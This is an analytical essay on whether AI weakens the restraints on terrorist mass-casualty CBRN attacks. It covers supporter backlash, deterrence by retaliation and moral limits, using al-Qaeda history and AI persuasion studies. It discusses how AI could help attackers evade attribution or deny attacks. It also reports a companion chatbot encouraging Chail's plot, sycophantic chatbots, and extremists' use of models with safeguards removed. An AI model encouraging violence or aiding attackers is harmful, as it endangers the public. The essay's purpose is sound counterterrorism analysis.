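Governments can try to make terrorists more aware of how their supporters would react to an attack. In *Will Terrorists Go Nuclear?*, Jenkins (2008) urged American leaders to say publicly that a nuclear attack would endanger the terrorists' own constituencies. Such a warning has no effect on a commander who has stopped listening to his superiors, as Zarqawi had with al-Qaeda's leaders.

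The argument is weakest where it relies on leaders controlling their members, and AI could weaken that control. A reckless faction that wanted an unconventional weapon used to need money and specialists from the wider organisation, so cautious leaders could refuse to help. If the faction can get much of the expertise from a model, the leaders lose some of that power. Boko Haram's commanders kept chatbots away from most of their fighters, which suggests that leaders can keep that power for a while. They would also still control much of the money and equipment needed for a physical weapon.

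### Doing without supporters

AI might also make a group less dependent on its supporters. CSIS expects AI to let small groups do work that used to take more people and money. It could also help them raise money through fake charities, forged identities and more convincing online scams. Donors to a fake charity don't know they are supporting terrorists, so they have no reason to stop giving after the group commits an atrocity.

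Terrorists have put money ahead of reputation before. According to Jenkins, they had avoided kidnapping for ransom because it might make them look like ordinary criminals, but the practice spread once it brought in tens of millions of dollars. Some groups also turned to extortion, drugs and legitimate investments, and many became less dependent on foreign governments. As state sponsorship declined, governments lost influence over these groups. Ordinary supporters could also lose influence if groups came to depend on them less.

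Suppose a group gets 80% of its resources from supporters, and an atrocity would drive half of them away, leaving the group with 40% less. If AI-assisted fraud and automation reduced the supporters' share to 50%, the group would lose only 25% of its resources after the same atrocity. The supporters would be just as angry, but ignoring them would do the group less harm. Even so, few organisations would accept a 25% loss lightly.

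Money is the easiest part of this support to replace. But Byman and Subrahmanian doubt that most groups will match professional criminals at fraud, and they note that banks and governments are getting better at tracing money. They also argue that AI may improve planning but does not replace an organisation. Villagers also hide fighters, feed them and don't tell soldiers where they are, and AI can do none of that. There is no sign that using chatbots has reduced Boko Haram's need for local support.

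A group can also depend on other militants, as al-Qaeda's central leadership did. Lahoud and colleagues report that in 2010 bin Laden wanted the North African branch to provide as much as 200,000 euros for attacks in the West. A leadership with its own income from fraud would not have to ask. It might then care less about its allies' opinions, but bin Laden also worried about what Muslims in general thought, and more money would not have changed that.

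The objection is therefore strongest for small groups with few local ties, which supporters never restrained much. If a large insurgency came to depend less on its supporters, the change would probably be slow and partial.

### Denying responsibility

A group that needs its supporters might try to deceive them. After killing people its supporters care about, it could release a fabricated recording of a rival or a government official admitting to the attack. CSIS warns that synthetic video and audio could add to the confusion after attacks, and that a fake may work even if few people fully believe it. Doubt about who was responsible might be enough to keep a wavering supporter from leaving.

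Terrorist groups care a great deal about this contest. Zawahiri told Zarqawi that more than half of their battle was taking place in the media. But the CSIS brief's examples are of groups publicising violence. The Islamic State's Afghan branch made synthetic news bulletins after the attack on Moscow's Crocus City Hall in March 2024, and a synthetic newsreader presented a report after an attack in Bamiyan, Afghanistan, that May.

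A group that wants an audience has a reason not to deny an attack, since it gets no credit if nobody knows who carried it out. It could claim responsibility in one language and deny it in another, and AI translation makes tailored messages easy to produce, but journalists and rivals would soon compare the two versions. Denial is more useful to attackers who mainly want to kill people, or who need to explain away an attack that went wrong.

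Supporters also have sources besides video. People in a small town may know which families have sons in the group and who was driving the truck. The group's enemies can also make fakes that blame it for atrocities it did not commit. Nobody seems to have tested whether synthetic denials keep supporters loyal after a real massacre. Any such effect would have to be very large to matter in an epidemic, because supporters would be burying relatives whatever they believed about the cause.

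### Killing more selectively

AI could also help a group kill fewer people whose deaths would offend its supporters. In *AI and the New Blueprint of Terrorism*, Fishman (2026) argues that the important change will be small groups' ability to attack selectively and from a distance, for example with drones that choose targets by themselves. He adds that many groups try to calibrate their violence rather than kill as many people as possible. Fishman, who used to lead Facebook's work against terrorist groups, has a commercial interest in AI safety because his company sells safety tools to AI developers. But his claim about calibration is consistent with al-Qaeda's letters, which contain repeated complaints about the wrong people dying.

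Suppose an insurgent group can bomb a checkpoint beside a market, killing five soldiers and 15 bystanders. It does this only twice a year because each attack infuriates the bystanders' relatives. With a more precise weapon, it kills five soldiers and one bystander per attack, and its supporters tolerate eight attacks a year. Annual deaths rise from 40 to 48, but bystander deaths fall from 30 to eight, and each attack kills six people instead of 20. The additional attacks would be a serious problem for the army and the police, but they would not bring the group closer to a mass-casualty attack.

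Selective weapons would be more dangerous if used by a group whose supporters want it to kill a whole community. Fishman thinks that simple models could already sort people by clothing or skin tone well enough for terrorists, who accept more mistakes than an army would. Such a group might kill many people without losing support. But it would need many successful strikes to kill hundreds with small drones. A contagious disease would still be a poor choice because it would also infect the group's supporters.

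## Fear of retaliation

A group whose supporters would forgive a massacre may still fear retaliation from the country it attacks. Retaliation can deprive a group of its territory, its leaders or the government that shelters it. This threat restrains attackers only if they have something they would hate to lose, expect investigators to identify them, and believe the country will retaliate.

The Bush administration's 2002 National Security Strategy stated that traditional deterrence would fail against a terrorist enemy. In *Deterring Terrorism*, Trager and Zagorcheva (2005) replied to critics of deterrence who thought terrorists were too irrational to weigh costs, too committed to fear punishment, or too hard to find.

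### Threats and offers

Trager and Zagorcheva treat deterrence as a bargain. The state threatens something the group values and offers, at least implicitly, to hold back if the group complies. The group has to believe both the threat and the offer, because if it expects to be bombed whatever it does, it gains nothing from restraint. A bargain also requires some outcome that both sides prefer to all-out conflict. Most terrorist groups care mainly about a local struggle, so the United States can usually find such an outcome. Trager and Zagorcheva think only parts of the al-Qaeda network have aims so opposed to America's that no bargain is possible.

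Members who are willing to die may still fear for their cause. In 1996 Israel bombarded southern Lebanon to break the armed movement Hezbollah, and 400,000 people fled north. Hezbollah kept firing rockets throughout, but in the agreement that ended the fighting it promised not to attack targets inside Israel, while Israel and its local allies promised not to attack Lebanese civilians. Trager and Zagorcheva judged in 2005 that the agreement had generally kept the conflict within bounds. It broke down the next year, when Israel and Hezbollah went to war.

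A large attack also needs financiers and other helpers, who are often less committed than the attackers. Trager and Zagorcheva recommend threatening them early, while success is still uncertain. They reason that a threat works when the expected punishment outweighs the benefit of a successful attack multiplied by its chance of success. AI that raised the chance of success would therefore make a hesitant financier harder to deter, even with the same expected punishment.

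Massive retaliation is different because it mostly follows attacks that succeed. Suppose a group values a successful attack at 500 units and would lose 700 if the victim identified it and struck back. The attack is worth making only if the chance of retaliation after a success is below about 71% (500/700). Ignoring losses from failed attempts, this threshold is the same whether the attack has a 2% or a 50% chance of success, because a higher chance of success raises the expected gain and the expected loss in proportion. AI therefore affects this restraint mainly by making attackers easier or harder to identify.

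### How often investigators find the attackers

The best-known figures on identifying attackers come from *Why States Won't Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, by the political scientists Lieber and Press (2013). No terrorist has ever used a nuclear weapon, so they studied a decade of other terrorist attacks. Researchers could name the attacker in only 40–45% of all cases, according to a review by Leah (2013), *Article Review 25*. The rate rises with the number of deaths. *The Sham of All Fears* (2013), Lieber and Press's summary of their work, puts it at roughly three-quarters for attacks that killed 100 people or more. It was 97% (36 out of 37) for attacks that killed at least ten people in the United States or a major ally. They think the rates are higher for these attacks because governments search much harder after a massacre.

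In the invented example, a 73% chance of retaliation gives an expected loss of 511 units, barely enough to deter the group. A 97% chance gives an expected loss of 679. The threat therefore seems much stronger for an attack on America or its close allies than for one elsewhere, provided that identification leads to a response.

Thirty-seven attacks are a small sample, and the true rate could plausibly be as low as 86%. Many groups also want credit for their attacks, which makes them easier to identify than a group determined to stay anonymous. Press points out that the United States had firmly attributed the September 11 attacks to al-Qaeda well before al-Qaeda claimed them. Investigators therefore don't always need a claim of responsibility, but this one case doesn't show how often they can identify the attackers without one.

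The 2001 anthrax letters are a closer but less reassuring precedent for a biological attack. Bergen writes in CTC Sentinel that they contained phrases such as "Death to America" and influenced President Bush's view of the terrorist threat. The FBI did not publicly name Bruce Ivins as the suspect until 2008. The letters killed too few people to be counted among the 37.

An attack with a contagious disease could be even harder to trace, because investigators might first have to establish that it was an attack. Bergen notes that the origin of COVID-19 remains in dispute. An attacker who expects years of argument about whether an outbreak was natural has less reason to fear a quick response.

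### The Taliban and the September 11 attacks

In 2001 the Taliban, who sheltered al-Qaeda, governed most of Afghanistan and so had a great deal to lose. In December 1999 the United States had threatened them over al-Qaeda's plots and asked Saudi Arabia to pass on the same threat.

Some evidence suggests that the Taliban took the danger seriously. A member of bin Laden's Arab entourage wrote that the Taliban leader, Mullah Omar, let bin Laden stay on condition that he did not plan attacks on American targets (described in Common Dreams, 2010). Dawn reported that the Taliban foreign minister feared al-Qaeda would bring destruction to Afghanistan. The official American inquiry found that in the summer of 2001 several senior al-Qaeda figures also thought they should respect Omar's opposition to attacking the United States (reproduced in Observer Research Foundation, 2004), but bin Laden went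 ahead with the attack.

Evidence pointed to al-Qaeda on the day of the September 11 attacks. American bombing began on 7 October 2001, and within about two months the Taliban had lost power and al-Qaeda had lost its Afghan sanctuary. The threat of retaliation had apparently deterred the Taliban leader and some of bin Laden's colleagues, but none of them could stop him. Deterring a government that shelters terrorists is of limited use if it cannot control them.

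Bin Laden may have gone ahead because he did not expect so strong a response. The 9/11 Commission (2004), the official inquiry, found that the United States had not made eliminating al-Qaeda a clear strategic objective before the attacks. Trager and Zagorcheva cite a count of 2,400 anti-American terrorist incidents between 1983 and 1998, only three of which led to military retaliation. They suggest that bin Laden may have taken the American withdrawals from Beirut and Somalia as signs of weakness. Jenkins also thought that bin Laden saw the United States as a paper tiger, according to *The bin Laden 9/11 strategy* (2011), a Bangor Daily News column that disputes Jenkins's account of why the strategy failed.

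Another explanation is that he wanted the retaliation. Trager and Zagorcheva acknowledge that terrorists may try to provoke a violent response because the deaths of bystanders bring them recruits. The threat of an invasion gives a leader who thinks this way a reason to attack.

If bin Laden miscalculated, the war should have made later American threats more believable. If he wanted a war, similar threats would still fail against a leader like him. The subtitle of *Bin Laden's Catastrophic Success* (Lahoud, 2021) is that al-Qaeda changed the world, but not in the way it expected. That fits a miscalculation somewhat better, but both explanations could be true, since he could have wanted a response and got a far larger one than he planned for.

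### Al-Qaeda after 2001

It is also unclear whether the invasion deterred al-Qaeda from using CBRN weapons afterwards. The Jamestown Foundation's *Three Explanations for al-Qaeda's Lack of a CBRN Attack*, published in 2007, suggests that al-Qaeda's leaders may have feared losing their new haven in Pakistan's tribal areas, because a CBRN attack on the West could have brought American troops across the border from Afghanistan.

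*Al-Qaeda and WMD Terrorism* (Harmouch, 2025) instead credits intelligence agencies, which spent years dismantling laboratories, breaking up plots and killing or capturing technical staff. The Jamestown article questions whether this is a sufficient explanation, because al-Qaeda carried out devastating conventional attacks in ten countries during the same period. Harmouch's explanation remains plausible, though, because a group under pressure might still be able to organise bombings but not to keep a laboratory running.

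The article also considers that al-Qaeda may have been waiting. Zawahiri reportedly called off a chemical attack on the New York subway because it was not a good enough sequel to September 11. Trager and Zagorcheva call a similar pattern "temporary deterrence", in which a group avoids provoking a stronger enemy while it prepares a larger strike. A long quiet period can therefore look like successful deterrence when the group is only building its capabilities. If AI sped up that work, the quiet period could end sooner.

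### Bin Laden's deterrent

Al-Qaeda's leaders also hoped to deter the United States. On 8 November 2001, bin Laden told the Pakistani journalist Hamid Mir in Kabul that al-Qaeda might respond in kind if America used chemical or nuclear weapons against it. "We have the weapons as deterrent," he said, according to the Combating Terrorism Center. When Mir asked where the weapons had come from, bin Laden refused to answer.

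Bin Laden was almost certainly bluffing. CNN's *U.S. Says No Evidence bin Laden Has Nuclear Weapons* (2001) reported that the American government said there was no evidence he had nuclear weapons. His threat applied only if America used chemical or nuclear weapons, and it did not stop the conventional war already under way.

In a 2023 book quoted by Harmouch, al-Qaeda's de facto leader, Saif al-Adel, argues that possessing weapons of mass destruction is the only way to deter America and other enemies, and that their use would depend on what the enemy did. A group that really saw the weapons this way would have reason to keep them in reserve and make sure its enemies knew about them. But other al-Qaeda writers whom Harmouch cites plainly want to use them, so the talk of deterrence is not very reassuring.

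AI assistance does not reduce a state's ability to retaliate, since the state has the same aircraft, soldiers and sanctions as before, but it could affect a government's willingness to use them. In 2001 the United States could dismiss bin Laden's claim to have chemical and nuclear weapons. A future government might find it harder to dismiss a similar claim about biological weapons from a group that had a few biologists and a capable model, and might hesitate to invade. It might also attack sooner. The United States invaded Iraq partly because it wrongly believed that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction and might give them to al-Qaeda.

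### Fewer links, better tools

Lieber and Press attribute the high identification rates mainly to ordinary intelligence work. *States Will Not Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, their policy brief for the Belfer Center, lists phone intercepts, computer surveillance, informants, routine detective work and tips from allies. Much of this work relies on plotters talking to other people. If an AI model replaces an outside chemist, investigators lose a person they might have traced, along with the calls and payments that would have connected him to the group.

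Suppose that each outside helper or supplier independently gives investigators a 20% chance of tracing an attack to the group behind it. A group with ten such contacts has an 89% chance of being traced, while a group with three has a 49% chance. With the 71% threshold from the earlier example, the threat of retaliation would deter the group with ten contacts but not the group with three, even if the victim always retaliated once it identified the group.

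Investigators have AI too. Byman and Subrahmanian's CSIS brief lists attributing attacks, analysing financial transactions and connecting fragmented datasets among AI's uses. If such tools raised the chance from each contact to 35%, three contacts would give a combined chance of about 73%, just enough to restore deterrence. A company that hosts a model may also have a record of the attacker's conversations. Nobody appears to have measured whether AI helps attackers or investigators more, and the answer may differ between a bomb, which leaves a crime scene, and a virus.

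Attackers could also use fabricated recordings to shift the blame to others. A group that wrongly thinks AI has made it untraceable will not be deterred by the risk of being found, even if that risk is high.

Small plots that leave few links for investigators to trace are often the work of people with no territory or sponsor, who never had much to fear from massive retaliation. AI could do more to reduce the fear of retaliation in a large organisation that used a tiny cell for an attack it meant to deny. The organisation would still have a great deal to lose, but it might no longer expect retaliation.

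### State sponsors

Governments that support terrorists are easier to find than the terrorists and usually have more to lose. Trager and Zagorcheva think a well-armed sponsor may get away with supporting small attacks. But they expect powerful states to remain able to deter support for large ones, because the victim's response is likely to grow with the scale of the attack.

Lieber and Press apply similar reasoning to nuclear weapons. A leader who did not fear retaliation could use the weapon himself, so a leader would give it to terrorists only if he expected to remain anonymous. He would want a group he had trusted for years, and that relationship would lead investigators back to him. Few groups have more than one or two sponsors, and in 2013 Pakistan was the only sponsor with nuclear weapons or enough material to make one.

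This reasoning is persuasive for deliberate transfers by governments, but less so for other routes. Leah notes that the material might come from an individual, such as the Pakistani nuclear scientist A. Q. Khan. A reader of *The Sham of All Fears* asked whether a government could blame a rogue part of its security services, and pointed out that Pakistan as a whole had suffered little for sheltering bin Laden. Press replied that no sane leader would risk his country on his enemies believing such an excuse. He accepted that a real rogue commander might one day obtain a bomb, a danger that threatening the state with retaliation would do less to prevent.

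Byman and Subrahmanian write that sponsors generally prefer limited, deniable help that avoids direct confrontation with a stronger enemy. AI gives them more ways to provide it, including technical support, propaganda and cyber assistance. But sponsors have reason to be careful, because advanced AI might give a group abilities that its sponsor did not foresee or want. Byman and Subrahmanian therefore expect sponsors to use AI mainly for influence campaigns, cyber disruption and targeted support rather than indiscriminate catastrophic attacks.

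Fear of retaliation probably restrains governments least in wartime. CSIS notes that Iran has many incentives to consider terrorism because of its current conflict with the United States and Israel. A government already under attack has less to lose, although it may still fear a larger war.

AI may also leave sponsors with less influence over the groups they support. A group that depends on a government for expertise has to consider that government's fear of retaliation, but it could ignore that fear if a model provided the expertise instead. This matters less for nuclear weapons, because no model can supply the material for a bomb. A group seeking a biological weapon might not need a sponsor at all. Lieber and Press's short list of suspects would then be of little use to investigators.

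### Where the threat still works

Several al-Qaeda affiliates again have territory to lose. Harmouch reports that al-Shabaab has retaken land in Somalia and that another affiliate, JNIM, has gained unprecedented territorial dominance in the Sahel. In Afghanistan, where the Taliban are back in power, the United Nations reported up to eight new al-Qaeda training camps in 2024.

Holding territory makes these groups easier to threaten, but a threat deters them only if they believe it. American forces have left Afghanistan and reduced their presence in Africa. The US director of national intelligence said in 2023 that her agencies could collect less information in Afghanistan than when troops were there. Militant leaders might see this as weakness, as bin Laden may have seen the US withdrawals from Beirut and Somalia. But they might also remember that the Taliban lost power for almost 20 years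 over an attack that the Taliban's leader had opposed.

Fear of retaliation should hold best when the leaders who decide on an attack would themselves lose territory, and when they expect the victim, a powerful state, to find them. AI does little to change what such leaders stand to lose. It could still make them willing to take the risk if they believed nobody would trace the attack to them. That is easier to imagine with a disease than with a nuclear bomb.

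## Ideology and moral limits

Some people would refuse to commit a mass killing because they think it is wrong, even if their supporters approved and nobody could trace it to them. Others think it is permissible in some circumstances, and a few think it is a duty. AI could affect these beliefs by making an attack easier or by producing arguments about whether it is right.

### Beliefs that forbid mass killing

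In May 2009 Dar Al-Ifta, the Egyptian state body that issues religious rulings, received a question about militants who claimed that Islamic law let them use weapons of mass destruction against non-Muslim countries. Its answer, *Weapons of mass destruction*, rejects the claim. The clerics wrote that only a ruler may declare war, and that such an attack would break treaties and kill women, children and Muslims living in the target country. The militants had compared these weapons to medieval catapults. The clerics replied that catapults did far less damage and that armies used them in wartime with a ruler's approval.

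Even this prohibition has limits. The clerics thought Muslim states should possess such weapons as a deterrent. Another scholar, Faysal Mawlawi, thought Muslims could use nuclear weapons in self-defence if an enemy used them first, according to Al Arabiya's *Egypt's Grand Mufti bans Muslim use of WMDs*.

Reluctance in militants' own writings would be better evidence of a moral limit than prohibitions from Egypt's official clerics, because a militant who regards those clerics as servants of a corrupt government will not care what they forbid. Reuven Paz, an Israeli researcher, reported something close to this in the Hudson Institute's *Global Jihad and WMD* (about 2005), where he found that the clerics and intellectuals who supplied jihadists with doctrine very rarely mentioned weapons of mass destruction. He suggested that the movement's devotion to martyrdom might explain this, since a suicide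 bomber demonstrates heroism in a way that someone who releases a poison may not.

But Paz also quotes a United Nations panel's conclusion, from January 2004, that only technical difficulties were keeping al-Qaeda from using chemical and biological weapons. The silence he found fits both views, because people who can't make a weapon have little reason to debate its use.

### Nasir al-Fahd's ruling

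On 21 May 2003 the Saudi cleric Nasir al-Fahd published what Paz calls the first fatwa, or religious ruling, on weapons of mass destruction. Answering an anonymous questioner, al-Fahd wrote that Muslims may use such weapons if they cannot defeat the infidels any other way, even if doing so kills all the infidels.

Jihadica's *Nasir al-Fahd's Ruling on WMD* summarises al-Fahd's reasoning. He argued first that the enemy had killed ten million Muslims, directly or indirectly, so Muslims could kill ten million in return. He also cited traditions about the Prophet that he took to permit burning an enemy's land, using catapults, and killing women and children when attackers cannot tell them apart from fighters. He thought the deaths of some Muslims were acceptable in a necessary jihad. Jihadica points out that the first argument fails because the principle al-Fahd relied on lets Muslims answer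 an enemy with the enemy's own weapons, and he did not claim that weapons of mass destruction had killed the ten million.

Saudi authorities arrested al-Fahd the following month and later made him renounce several of his rulings against the government. In January 2005, while in prison, he withdrew the renunciation.

Analysts still disagree about what the ruling reveals. In 2008 al-Qaeda's deputy leader, Zawahiri, repeated much of it in a book, including the passage about ten million deaths. Rolf Mowatt-Larssen, who had led the CIA's work on terrorists and weapons of mass destruction, took this as an explicit statement of intent. In RFE/RL's *Do we "get" Al-Qaeda and its goals?*, he said that al-Qaeda could not kill ten million people by flying aircraft into buildings, so Zawahiri must have had something like a nuclear weapon in mind. Brynjar Lia, a Norwegian analyst, thought Zawahiri was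 mainly answering Islamists who complained that al-Qaeda killed more Muslims than Westerners. Lia's team had surveyed jihadist training manuals and found little about unconventional weapons, and the recipes it did find did not work.

Lia's reading has held up better. In the Belfer Center's *Islam and the Bomb*, published in January 2011, Mowatt-Larssen suggested that Zawahiri's book might be part of the preparation for an attack on the United States larger than September 11, possibly within a year or two. No such attack came. Zawahiri may have intended one and lacked the means, but the outcome suggests that a religious justification is a poor guide to what a group is about to do. Anne Stenersen, who has studied al-Qaeda's thinking on these weapons, notes that people often cite al-Fahd's ruling as evidence of a clear intention to use them. The ruling shows only that one cleric thought their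 use permissible.

Paz also describes a former al-Qaeda trainer, Abu Musab al-Suri, who went well beyond permitting weapons of mass destruction. In late 2004 al-Suri criticised bin Laden for not putting them on the September 11 aircraft, and he called for elite squads that knew how to use them. But even he wanted them in order to fight the United States on equal terms, and did not value the deaths for their own sake.

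Al-Fahd's condition that there be "no other way" to win makes this kind of belief more sensitive to AI than an outright prohibition would be, because whether the condition is met depends partly on what else a group can do. If AI made a group's conventional attacks much more effective, a militant who took the condition seriously would have less excuse for using a virus. But al-Fahd also cited a saying that believers should carry out orders to the best of their ability, so a group that became more capable might feel obliged to do more. The condition is also a weak restraint on anyone who already wants to attack, because militants judge for themselves whether they have met it.

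### Doctrines that call for mass death

The death of most or all people is the goal of some doctrines. Apocalyptic groups may believe a catastrophe will purify the world. Some extreme environmentalists regard humanity as a disease of the planet. There are also philosophical arguments that ending all life would be good because it would end suffering, although philosophers usually discuss these as objections to a theory, not as plans.

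The philosopher Émile Torres has studied people who might want to destroy the world. In *Who would destroy the world?* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2016), Torres argues that researchers have focused much more on dangerous technologies than on the people who might use them, and illustrates the point with two imaginary worlds. In the first, almost everybody has access to many world-destroying weapons. In the second, only one such weapon exists, and a quarter of the population has access to it. The second world would still be more dangerous if people there wanted to use the weapon and nobody in the first world did.

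In a later paper, *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, Torres (2023) gives historical examples of such people and also asks who would have been most responsible if a global catastrophe had happened. The people who would be most responsible for a catastrophe may not be the ones who would want one, and Torres thinks researchers should study both groups.

Extreme beliefs alone do not make someone an attacker. A person who expects God to end the world at the appointed time may see no need to hasten it. Paz found Islamists who described weapons of mass destruction as "Doomsday" weapons that would accompany the end of the world, but they were expressing hopes rather than making plans. By contrast, the founders of R.I.S.E., who wanted to kill most of humanity and start again, and the leader of Aum Shinrikyo tried to bring about the disaster themselves.

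For some terrorists, ideology is a motive for the attack, so there is no moral restraint for AI to erode. The same is true of many of those the FBI calls nihilistic violent extremists.

### Why technical help leaves moral beliefs alone

The main reason to expect AI assistance to leave moral limits alone is that technical help doesn't justify violence. For example, a model that explains how to keep cells alive gives its user no reason to think that killing thousands of people is right.

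The argument depends on people deciding what is right before they look for the means, but they may sometimes do the reverse. Paz suggests that jihadists may have embraced martyrdom partly because they lost their Afghan facilities in 2001 and could no longer work on more ambitious weapons. If so, they adapted their doctrine to what they could do, and a group that gained new abilities through AI might do the same.

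Al-Qaeda's defence of the September 11 attacks also came late. According to *Killing in the Name of Islam*, a study of that defence, critics had been denouncing the attacks as un-Islamic for months before al-Qaeda published its first extended religious justification for killing civilians, on 24 April 2002. Al-Qaeda's leaders may have acted first and found the arguments afterwards. But the statement may only have spelled out what they already believed, since bin Laden had issued a fatwa in 1998 that Mowatt-Larssen thinks foreshadowed the attacks.

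Al-Qaeda felt it needed a religious justification. A model could draft one in minutes, but jihadists care who issues a ruling. Militants took al-Fahd's opinion seriously because he was a trained cleric with a following, and few would accept the same text from a chatbot. A cleric who was already sympathetic could use AI to write faster, but a shortage of such texts has never been much of an obstacle.

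### AI as a persuader

AI could also change moral beliefs by arguing about them, and by 2026 it was very good at arguing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading models with human persuaders in four experiments, with 18,978 text conversations and 6,923 participants. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

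The AI models moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the issues, prepared for about eight hours and stood to win up to £1,000. The models also beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points. Among people who initially opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of humans.

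The models' advantage seems to come from the amount of information they provide. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When researchers limited them to human message lengths and typing speeds, the models made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. False claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones, so arguments for an extremist cause would not necessarily be less persuasive if the facts were against it.

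The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to an AI gave 21 pence more on average than the control group, while professional fundraisers raised donations by about 7 pence.

Most of these effects faded. After five to ten months, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the fundraising experiment, the researchers detected no effect on a new donation.

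People in these experiments had agreed to talk about a topic the researchers chose. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to ordinary use. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups for eight weeks. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Another used a normal chatbot, and the third did too but then had one openly persuasive conversation.

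Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how much people typically differ), equivalent to one percentage point on a yes-or-no question, compared with 0.36, or 21 points, for the single open conversation. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot make its users sit through an argument. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) similarly finds no evidence that AI's success in experiments has carried over to the outside world.

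That is less reassuring about extremists, who often seek out such arguments. Someone who asks a model to explain why unbelievers deserve to die has chosen the subject himself, so the result for open conversations may be more relevant. But he probably already agrees with much of the answer, which leaves less for the model to change.

### From political opinions to violent intent

Changing someone's opinion on an economic policy is very different from making him willing to commit murder. Many people have never thought hard about a given policy and lose nothing by changing their minds. The belief that killing children is wrong is much more deeply held, and family and friends reinforce it every day. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which people deferred to AI's moral advice, though not blindly, so AI can influence moral views too. But researchers cannot ethically try to talk volunteers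 into mass murder, and nobody has measured how well AI could do it.

Changing an opinion may not change behaviour either. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), by several of the same researchers, reports sizeable effects on political behaviour, including signing petitions and donating. But the conversations that changed opinions most were not necessarily the ones that changed behaviour. A plotter would also have to stay persuaded throughout a CBRN plot, which may take a year, whereas signing a petition takes a minute.

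Small average effects are still hard to dismiss, because a mass-casualty attack needs only a few unusual people. Suppose willingness to commit mass murder follows a bell curve and only people more than four standard deviations above the average, about 32 in a million, would act. If everybody moved towards violence by the 0.034 standard deviations found for covert persuasion, the number would rise to about 37. A shift of 0.36 would raise it to about 136.

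These figures are almost certainly too high. They rest on the assumptions that a million people all have the conversation, that people near the threshold respond like everyone else, and that the effect lasts. Still, they show that an average effect too small to matter in an election could matter more at the extreme.

### Chatbots that encourage violence

The best-known court case is that of Jaswant Singh Chail, whom police arrested at Windsor Castle on Christmas Day 2021 with a crossbow. He had come to kill Queen Elizabeth II, and had discussed the plan with a chatbot he treated as his girlfriend, which encouraged him. A British court convicted him of treason. The case shows that a chatbot can support a violent plan, but Chail might have acted without one. He also targeted only one person, so the case is weak evidence that a chatbot could overcome someone's objection to killing thousands.

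The experiments on political opinion may be a poor guide to a relationship like Chail's. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can examine, from manipulation, which deceives them. A companion chatbot may influence a lonely person through affection and approval, with little argument. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) cites a finding that sycophantic chatbots, which tend to flatter their users, validate people's beliefs almost 50% more often than humans do, and that people trust them more than other chatbots. A friend who heard about a plan to attack a castle might instead laugh, argue or call the police.

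In their CSIS brief, Byman and Subrahmanian cite a report that at least one al-Qaeda affiliate has offered a guide to radicalising potential recruits with chatbots. They worry that a chatbot could act as recruiter, mentor and confidant to someone isolated, but they warn against simple causal claims, since most isolated people never become terrorists and most people who see extremist material reject it. There is still no good public evidence of how many recruits such chatbots have produced, if any.

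Studies of conspiracy theories are closer to the subject of extremist belief than studies of economic policy are. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued either for or against it. The models could substantially raise or lower belief, and participants trusted AI more after it had argued for the conspiracy. However, the participants had not already made up their minds, and believing in a conspiracy is very different from being willing to kill for it.

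### Chatbots that dissuade

The same study also gives grounds for optimism. Large changes of mind were more common when the models argued against a conspiracy theory than when they argued for it, and a later correction reversed the harm. Simply telling the models to use only accurate information made them much worse at promoting conspiracy theories, and one leading model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote them.

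*Just the Facts* (2026) examines why AI conversations weaken such beliefs. Several versions of the conversation lowered belief by roughly 9 to 14 points, including one framed as a debate and one in which participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. Only the version in which the AI had to argue without evidence or reasoned counterargument worked far less well.

Many violent ideologies depend on factual claims that a model could challenge, such as the existence of a secret plot against a race or religion, or al-Fahd's figure of ten million dead. A model could also explain to a young man who had read only al-Fahd why the Egyptian clerics objected to al-Fahd's use of scripture. Evidence would be less useful against someone who accepts the facts and simply hates humanity.

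Dissuasion also requires the person to keep talking to a model that disagrees with him. A committed militant can switch to one that doesn't, including an open-weight model with its safeguards removed. Someone just becoming interested in extremism is more likely to be using an ordinary assistant, and his mind is also easier to change. Mainstream chatbots may therefore prevent some radicalisation that goes unreported, while cases like Chail's reach the courts and the newspapers, so the public record can't show which effect is larger.

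### How firmly the restraint holds

AI does little to weaken a settled belief that mass killing is wrong. Technical help does not affect it, and the persuasion experiments give little reason to think that a chatbot could overturn it in many people. Conditional beliefs like al-Fahd's are less secure, because a new capability can change how militants apply the condition, and because people who already accept most of the argument need less persuading.

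Some doubt remains because attempts are so rare. Righetti estimates that science graduates without AI make 0.03 attempts a year per million people, or three per 100 million. If AI persuaded one more person in 100 million to try each year, the attempt rate would rise by a third. An experiment with a few thousand volunteers could not detect a change that small in either direction.

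## Attackers whom these restraints do not bind

An organisation that could build a CBRN weapon may choose not to because it fears losing its supporters or territory. A lone actor usually has neither, and a cult that expects the world to end may not care about keeping them. Such attackers have rarely had the skill to make a CBRN weapon, so their lack of these fears has made little difference. But if AI helps unskilled people most, it will add capability mainly where the other restraints are weakest. The public would then be less safe, even though the fear of losing supporters or facing retaliation would still deter the same groups as before.

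### Skill and intent

Holden Karnofsky wrote in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) that only a small percentage of people have the expertise to develop a given chemical or biological weapon, and even fewer have both the expertise and the desire to do so. A model that could stand in for a human expert would give any determined person an expert adviser, so the rarity of that combination would offer much less protection.

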